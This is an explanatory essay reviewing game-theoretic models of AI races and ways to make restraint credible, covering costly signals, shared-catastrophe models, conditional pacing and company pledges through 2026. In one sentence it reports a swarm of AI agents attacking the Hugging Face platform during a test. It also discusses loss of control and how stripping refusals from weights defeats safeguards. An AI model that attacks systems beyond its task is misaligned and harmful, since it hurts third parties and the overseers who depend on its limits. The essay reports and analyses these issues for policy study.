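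The games cover four kinds of costly signal, a classification that comes from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When A pays | Possible example | Can it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits B | Loss of reputation after a public promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules | No |
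| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it shows restraint | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is worth at least 50 |

Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can show that A is restrained, because an aggressive government would spend more on the signal than a restrained one. A restrained A would spend up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 by exploiting B afterwards. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained A would be willing to send. In the crises discussed in the previous section, by contrast, the leaders who meant what they said were willing to spend more.

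A penalty of 50 for exploiting B works even though it doesn't reveal A's intentions. Both kinds of government accept the penalty to avoid a war, and neither then exploits B. But it is hard to see where such a penalty would come from. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the damage to America's reputation would still be some deterrent, but probably not enough on its own.

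They consider reducible costs more promising, because a deposit doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish A later. In Powell's example, a deposit works like a cost of fighting later. If the rising side would forfeit 2.5 by fighting in the next period, it could get only 5.5 that way, so it could credibly offer a deal worth 5.05 today. The declining side would then have no reason to attack, even if war cost it nothing. But the deposit would have to be worth a quarter of everything at stake. In Patell and Guest's game, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway, which might discourage A from paying one to a rival it doesn't trust.

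The type shift problem can undo a signal that B would otherwise have believed. B would lose 20 by fighting and 100 by being exploited, so if it is relying on A's good intentions, it should wait only if it thinks the chance that A will turn aggressive is at most 20 per cent. The problem is less serious if A faces a penalty of 50, because that would also restrain an aggressive government, unless the new leaders value dominance at more than 50.

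### Removing the option

A stronger kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make exploitation impossible. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use those abilities even when the government asks.

Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would have trouble verifying it if they did. Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily remove its refusals. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country. Even a system that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries useful for weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A rule that every system must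 pass its limits on to its successor could prevent the latter, but it would also make it harder for people to correct an AI system that turned out to have the wrong goals.

Patell and Guest also discuss narrower mechanisms, which they call speculative. In one, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids the question of when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips all along. But chips that seem valuable now may be a small loss to a country with a decisive advantage, and that country might be able to take them back by force.

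Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To trust them, rivals would have to know that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal and couldn't be tricked into detecting an attack that hadn't happened. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace would be easier to check, because it only has to detect its own location. Automatic degradation would shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. A false alarm could do great damage, and a rival might try to cause one.

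None of this is likely to happen soon. For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest a package of weaker measures, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or was expected to by the president. An attack using AI might not involve members of the armed forces or last that long. Some reassurances could also backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for instance, might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

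Patell and Guest don't think any of these measures would be enough alone. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them, even the whole package would probably fail without technical breakthroughs. But rivals are unlikely to be that sure. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that A would get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that A would then exploit it. B's overall chance of being exploited is then about 25 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent at which B would rather fight. If the package lowers only the last figure, from 60 per cent to 40, the overall chance falls to about 17 per cent and B waits.

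This seems the best argument for trying restraint, since it requires only that rivals become somewhat less afraid. If B expects to catch up eventually, the promise may need to last only until then.

### Could AI bring a decisive advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and others have claimed that a large enough lead in AI could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest are unsure, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Finding most of an enemy's nuclear submarines would not be enough if the remaining ones could still destroy several cities.

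Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might overpower a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was slightly less advanced. A decisive advantage might therefore require a very large lead, which may be hard to get. Followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the highest level would stop a determined effort by a major state, and say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even if AI designs them.

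The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research. A small lead might then grow quickly, as each system helped to build a better one. If that happened, the gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models could matter far more than it does now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question, since the gains from each round of improvement might shrink.

The risk of war depends more on what rivals believe than on who is right. A government that expects to keep up by copying or theft has less reason to attack, even if it is mistaken, while one that fears permanent defeat may attack even if such a defeat was never possible. AI could also make nuclear powers nervous just by appearing able to find their submarines and missiles.

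### How likely is a preventive attack?

Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about the risk of war over AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues consider preventive conflict likely, while Burdette and colleagues think AI probably won't cause the next big war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

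Some historical evidence supports each side. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but the political scientist Jack Levy argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and wrote that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The Soviet arsenal kept growing, but the United States did not attack.

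Powell's example probably overstates the temptation to attack an AI rival. It assumes that the winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, whereas an attack on data centres might delay the rival's project by only a year or two. The attacker would also have to know which sites mattered and that the rival had no others.

How much B would lose by attacking matters even more. In Patell and Guest's game, with the figures above, B attacks if it thinks the chance of being exploited is more than 20 per cent. If the attack would probably lead to nuclear war and B would lose 90, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. If B could sabotage the project secretly and lose only 5, a chance just over 5 per cent would be enough.

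## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains a race

An AI system that escaped human control could ruin every country, including the one that built it. This prospect might restrain developers, much as the fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. As a deterrent, a shared catastrophe has an advantage over a threat, because it can't be a bluff if nobody has to decide to carry it out.

But a punishment deters only if the target can avoid it by holding back. If a rival is about to take the same gamble anyway, a developer faces the danger whatever it does, and the danger gives it no reason to wait. Models of the AI race reach opposite conclusions about shared catastrophes largely because they disagree about how much of the risk a developer can remove by its own restraint. (In the examples below, the formulas come from the named papers and the payoffs are illustrative.)

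### What rivals should know about each other

According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) contains the first formal model of developers who cut corners on safety to win. Each developer has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its system works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

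A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A developer with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the equilibrium risk of disaster with two developers.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
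| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when developers don't even know their own capabilities. Such ignorance is plausible, since a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AGI is to build.

To see why knowledge is dangerous, suppose that both developers know one is ahead by 0.4, and that enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. The follower would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's victory. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, so that the follower could only tie, even if it took no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

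Full information isn't always worse than partial information. In the last row of the table, the maximum capability is so low that every developer is weak, and a developer that knows only its own weakness takes large risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that revealing capabilities has opposing effects, since rivals that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less. Secrecy would be a poor safety policy in any case, because rivals who can't see each other's work can't check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

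More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five developers instead of two, the 0 per cent in the first row becomes 60.

In this model, a worse catastrophe restrains the race. If enmity is 0.1, a developer gains 0.1 by winning instead of losing to a safe rival, and would lose 0.9 if a disaster happened instead of that safe defeat. An enmity this low can therefore mean that the rivals like each other, or that they see disaster as nine times as bad as victory is good. With a maximum capability of 2 and full information, the risk falls from 42 per cent to about 5. Each developer can reduce the danger by taking precautions, which matter if it wins.

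### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the end of a race, when either side could deploy AGI, and finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect. The first to deploy is the leader, which pays an investment I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise, each side suffers a catastrophe that costs it D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

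Leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = −(1 − π)D

Suppose π is 0.6, I is 10 and D is 100. Each side then has an expected loss of 40 from the catastrophe, whichever of them deploys. Because this loss is the same whether a developer leads or follows, leading is better if 0.6V is more than 10. A racer therefore deploys once the prize V exceeds 16.7. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if 0.6V is more than 50, so the prize must exceed 83.3.

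Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If the prize is 50, for example, the leader can expect −20 and the follower −40. Each side hurries to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to about 683, but developers still deploy for any prize above 16.7. They now expect a loss in many cases where they would have expected a gain. Tan says the suicide region grows with the size of the catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe does have some effect on the decision to deploy. If the chance of success were only 0.3, a developer would need a prize above 33.3, because it would be less likely to collect it.

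Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack survives. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −40, so nothing offsets the expected loss from attacking. If the numbers above applied to a surprise attack with a 60 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, the attacker would need a prize of 83.3. With a 10 per cent chance, it would need 1,000. More destructive retaliation would raise both figures. The contrast is less sharp in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first, because waiting no longer guarantees survival.

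The catastrophe matters again if developers differ in how safe they are, or think they do. Suppose A puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and B's at 0.5. Letting B go first would add 10 to A's expected loss, which equals the cost of A's investment, so A would deploy for a prize worth almost nothing. A larger catastrophe would give it even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies this way. If every developer thinks it is the safest, most of them must be wrong, but they all speed up. A would have more reason to wait if it trusted B's precautions more than its own. If it put B's chance of success at 0.7, it would need a prize above 33.3, instead of the 16.7 it would need if it thought they were equally safe.

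### Deposits and shared prizes

Since the shared loss is the same for leaders and followers, Tan looks for remedies that change how much a developer gains by leading rather than following. One is private liability. Before deploying, a developer would deposit money with an independent custodian, and it would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. The deposit has to come first because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

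A planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy only for a prize above 150. Tan calculates that a deposit of twice D, or 200 in this example, would make developers wait for the same prize. His formula assumes that a developer loses the deposit only when its system fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time. But under the rule he describes, a developer would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so a deposit of 80 would be enough.

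Tan accepts that neither sum could be raised if D were the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks liability is better suited to disasters that society would survive, and adds that even a small deposit would raise the threshold somewhat. A developer might also decide that dominating its rivals was worth the deposit. Deposits between states raise the further problem of who would hold the money, as do the deposits that Patell and Guest propose as signals of restraint.

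The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan draws on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal to spread the benefits of AI by having the winner hand over part of its gains. The table shows how large the prize must be before a developer deploys, depending on the share that goes to the follower.

| Follower's share | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 20.8 |
| 30% | 41.7 |
| 40% | 83.3 |
| 44% | 150 |
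| 50% | No prize is large enough |

Giving the follower a small share of the prize has little effect, because the leader still gets most of it. The share needed to reach the planner's threshold also rises with the size of the catastrophe. If D were 1,000, the follower would need about 49 per cent.

A promise to share the prize runs into the commitment problem, because a winner that dominated its rivals completely, as Tan assumes, could break it and keep everything. The promise is more believable if the winner's advantage would be limited, but then developers have less reason to rush.

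Tan also considers monitoring. A leader that can see its rival is years away from AGI can take its time over safety. But near the end of the race, a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unfinished system. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding about close rivals who know each other's capabilities. Tan therefore recommends monitoring only together with prize-sharing.

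### Models in which restraint can last

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build AGI first, and both suffer a loss c if either accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of being first.

If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 84 − c, so joint restraint is stable if c is more than 24. In general, c must exceed the difference in payoff between first and second place (here 80) multiplied by the increase in a country's chance of coming first from accelerating alone (here 30 percentage points).

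But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating and 36 − c by holding back. The loss from the catastrophe, c, is subtracted either way, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 24 and joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough catastrophe makes restraint possible, but they stress that the countries would still need to verify each other's conduct.

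So the two models agree on the best reply to a rival that is racing. According to Tan, they differ because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default".

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn money from AI while they work towards AGI. Suppose c is only 10, so accelerating alone would gain a country 14 if AGI arrived in the current round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 1.6 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 14 more. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems distant. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also extends a race model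 to include risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues go further, because in their model a state can reduce the danger even when its rival races. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and prioritise safety. A state that pauses moves more slowly but may still win, and its system is then safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, so that is the overall risk when both states race. If the states are equal and only one pauses, it has about an 18 per cent chance of winning under the assumptions used here, which lowers the overall risk to about 12 per cent.

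The model measures the cost of catastrophe, C, against the value of a safe win, which is 1. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on C and on how far ahead one state is. The table gives the range of C for each world when losing is worth nothing and speed matters a great deal. The last column is for a front-runner that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

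| World | What the states do | C with equal states | C with a clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is again a stag hunt. The important addition is Safe Harmony, in which a state does better to pause even if it is sure that its rival will race. With equal states, this happens once C is above 8.9, because the small reduction in risk is then worth more than the better odds of winning. In Subversion, the front-runner can pause and still win about 62 per cent of the time, but the laggard doesn't fear catastrophe enough to give up its chance of overtaking.

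A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier here too. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, equal states would leave Preemption at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6 and reach Safe Harmony at 5.9 instead of 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15 per cent risk on surveys of experts. They cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. But these surveys don't measure how much riskier it is to race than to pause, which is the figure the model requires, and the model treats a pause as perfectly safe. The general result doesn't depend on the exact figure. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, equal states would leave Preemption at a C of 2.9 and reach Safe Harmony at 5.2.

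### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan compares going first with going second, and leaves out the case where neither side deploys. That case would be worth 0 to each side, so with a prize of 50, a developer that expected its rival to wait would have no reason to deploy and get −20. The suicide region is then a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this reasoning to argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected payoff once the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent, and a joint pause is then stable.

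A's choice depends on how likely its rival is to deploy if A waits. Call this probability q. With a prize of 50, A can expect −20 if it deploys now and −40q if it waits, so it should deploy only if q is above 50 per cent. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying is worth −380 and waiting −400q, so A should deploy only if q is above 95 per cent. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether A deploys or waits only if A is certain that its rival will deploy. If A has any doubt, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe will restrain it.

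This also affects Tan's claim that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. If a warning shot made both sides expect a worse catastrophe, each would need more certainty before deploying, and each would know that the other had seen it too. But it could still speed up developers who think they are safer than their rivals.

In Tan's favour, q covers the whole time that A would have to wait. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of deploying each year, the chance that it deploys within four years is 59 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent limit. A developer might therefore be willing to wait one year but not four, unless the rival also agreed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing deals with this kind of conditional restraint. In pacing, developers slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

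Restraint can help even when the rival is certain to deploy, if a second project adds to the danger. Suppose the leader can't stop the follower from deploying too, and each system has an independent 40 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Deploying both then carries a 64 per cent risk, compared with 40 per cent for one. With the original numbers, A would gain 20 by going first but add 24 to its expected loss, so it would do better to hold back. Tan excludes this case by assuming that the race ends with the first deployment.

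Some dangers also fall mainly on whoever goes first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of AI, and weakened liberal democracy. If A's project provoked an attack on A, that loss would not cancel and would work like Tan's deposit. In the example, an expected loss of more than 20 from such an attack would make A prefer second place.

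There is little direct evidence about what rivals would do if a leading developer held back. Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, and that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence safety team in May 2024. This fits his model, but it fits the Trust world equally well, since two states that each expect the other to race will both race. Roussel and colleagues cite an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued against a ban on superintelligence by pointing to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue it with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba made that plan while American companies were racing, so it is also weak evidence of what the company would do if they stopped.

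Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet begun, because they count a country as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before others. They also think that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a developer that treats q as fixed may help to raise it by racing. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, which a foreign government could reasonably take as a sign that American restraint was unlikely.

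Theory gives some reason to expect restraint from a rival that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up. The result is different for highly hostile rivals, so the model is least reassuring in the cases people fear most.

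Roussel and colleagues instead offer evidence about beliefs, arguing that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, which would move the race towards Trust or Safe Harmony. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These show concern, but none required a government to concede an advantage to a rival. Fear of losing the race may also have grown, and in their model pausing becomes rational only if the perceived cost of catastrophe is high relative to the winner's advantage.

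How much a pause would achieve also depends on how soon the follower could deploy. Suppose the prize is worth 50, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and the follower is certain to deploy as soon as it can. Waiting is better for the leader only if the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 per cent to below 20. With an American lead of about seven months, safety researchers would have roughly that long to reduce the risk enough, or longer if a pause in the United States also slowed Chinese developers.

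## Slowing down on condition that rivals do

A developer that waits alone may hand the lead to its rival, which is why even the risk of a terrible catastrophe doesn't make anyone hold back in Tan's model. But developers can watch each other for years and adjust their speed. One can slow down for as long as the other does, and race again if the other speeds up. If racing is the best reply to a racing rival, then saying it will do this is a warning, which is credible without any commitment.

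Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when the prospect of a renewed race is enough to restrain two companies that care only about profit. They think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (its maximum). Its capability is the sum of its progress so far, so a year at full speed adds 1 and a year at half speed adds 0.5. The more capable company sets the frontier. Safety research and public institutions also improve, and the model represents this as a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1.

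There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both companies face a hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing AI systems stay risky until the threshold rises to their level.

Until a disaster happens, a company's profit depends on both capabilities:

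Profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger, so both companies earn more when both advance. As an illustration, let α be 0.5, β be 0.3 and g be 0.5. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 20 per cent a year. If both keep to the speed of the threshold, it grows by only 10 per cent, but they run no risk. (All the yearly rates here are continuous ones.)

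Suppose that the hazard, λ, is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold, and that companies discount future profits at a yearly rate r. If they start level and on the threshold, each company's future profits are worth this many times its current yearly profit:

Both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With these numbers, that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent a year, which is also the growth that the companies give up by slowing down. At a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing is worth 5 times current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 times current profit if the hazard is 5 per cent, 5 times if it is 10 per cent, and 3.3 times if it is 20 per cent. (The discount rate has to be above 20 per cent in this example, because otherwise a race without risk would be worth an infinite amount.)

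A limit of 10 per cent is very high for everyone else. At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within five years is about 36 per cent, and both companies would still expect to earn more by racing. The calculation includes only the companies' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies which also cared about the harm to society would be more willing to pace.

### When the prospect of a race is enough

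Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a company always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it draws level. A company that is ahead waits for its rival, sometimes after a further sprint, unless the frontier is so far above the threshold that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once they are level, the companies race up to the threshold and then advance as it rises. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up.

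| Hazard per year | In general | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not |
| 10% to 25% | Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 25% | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and the racing strategy is not |

If the hazard grows as the frontier moves away from the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing would be as profitable as it is under the growing one.

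Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium when the hazard is well above 10 per cent. When both companies slow from 1 to 0.5, each loses 25 percentage points of growth from its own progress but regains 15 because its rival's progress does it less harm. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 25 points, so against a rival that never slows, it will do this only to escape a hazard of more than 25 per cent. A company that is level with such a rival can't escape the hazard by slowing down, since the rival keeps pushing the frontier up.

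In the middle range, the companies can hold each other to the slower pace with what economists call a grim trigger. Both keep to the slower pace until one breaks away, and then both race for ever. If the hazard is 20 per cent, a company that breaks away exchanges a future worth 5 times its current profit for one worth 3.3 times. The rival's threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a company that will race from then on. Below 10 per cent, the same threat doesn't deter a company from breaking away, because it prefers the resulting race to the slower pace.

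Under the grim trigger, one breach ends the arrangement permanently. In the model, each company sees exactly what the other has done, so neither races by mistake. Real developers would have to infer this from leaks, benchmark scores and chip orders, and a false alarm could end the arrangement as easily as a real breach. If the response were milder, such as racing only until the other side has lost its gain, the arrangement would survive more mistakes, but the threat would deter less.

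Pacing is also harder to start if the frontier is already well above the threshold. With a hazard of 20 per cent, two evenly matched companies will pause only if the threshold would catch up with the frontier within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing despite the danger.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the speed of the threshold. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two limits would fall from 10 and 25 per cent to 4 and 10 per cent. But profit-seeking companies won't necessarily choose the safest arrangement. For some hazards in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

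### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for AI systems that companies use in-house before release. They assume that capabilities become visible, earn profit and create risk only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly races for a year while its rival paces gains a lead of 0.5. Even if the rival then races too, the first company's profit stays about 16 per cent higher than if both had raced from the start. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break away.

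The table applies their formula to the same illustrative numbers, with a discount rate of 30 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 55 months |

Below 10 per cent, pacing fails with any lag, and from 25 per cent upwards it can hold with any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

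A four-month lag is realistic, since Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The same lag hides more progress when development speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

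Companies that want to slow down if their rivals do can therefore gain by letting outsiders see their internal progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy made the race safer, but each developer chose its precautions only once, so none could reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach.

### What companies have promised

Two company policies already make caution depend on rivals. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead. This resembles the pacing strategy, in which only the leader waits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would announce the change. This is closer to the threat to resume racing, but weaker safeguards would also make OpenAI's own systems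 more dangerous.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
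2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei said that some forms of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check the other's compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord covers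 internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to slow frontier AI development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

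| Pledge | Condition | Who can check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: delay development if the risk is serious | Anthropic has a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic, since rivals' best models may be unreleased | Reputation, and possibly a fine |
| OpenAI, 2025: keep its safeguards | Rivals have comparable safeguards | The public, if OpenAI announces a change | Reputation, and possibly a fine |
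| Anthropic, September: admit evaluators | None | The evaluators | Reputation |
| White House accord: internal controls and outside auditors | Signing is voluntary | The auditors | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic, November: start training at least six weeks late | Longer if safety progress is too slow | Anthropic | Reputation, and legal risk if it misled investors |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | Applies to models that advance the frontier | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
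| OpenAI, November: safeguards before each threshold | The industry agrees on shared standards | OpenAI names nobody | OpenAI names no penalty |

The fines come from SB 53, a 2025 California law that lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. That is a tiny sum for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The policies also contain exceptions, so a company that uses one hasn't broken its commitment.

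Anthropic's recent promises don't depend on what rivals do. This makes them easier to start, because nobody has to move first, but gives OpenAI no extra reason to slow down. An earlier Anthropic pledge would have applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches describes it as one that "never has to be kept". Such a pledge is easy to escape, since a single holdout releases all the others. The grim trigger avoids this weakness in a race between two companies because both start by pacing and stop only after a breach.

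Outsiders also can't tell how much the training delay changed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger behind Tech Trenches believes there was a real delay, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work. But its smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

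Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to object, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise.

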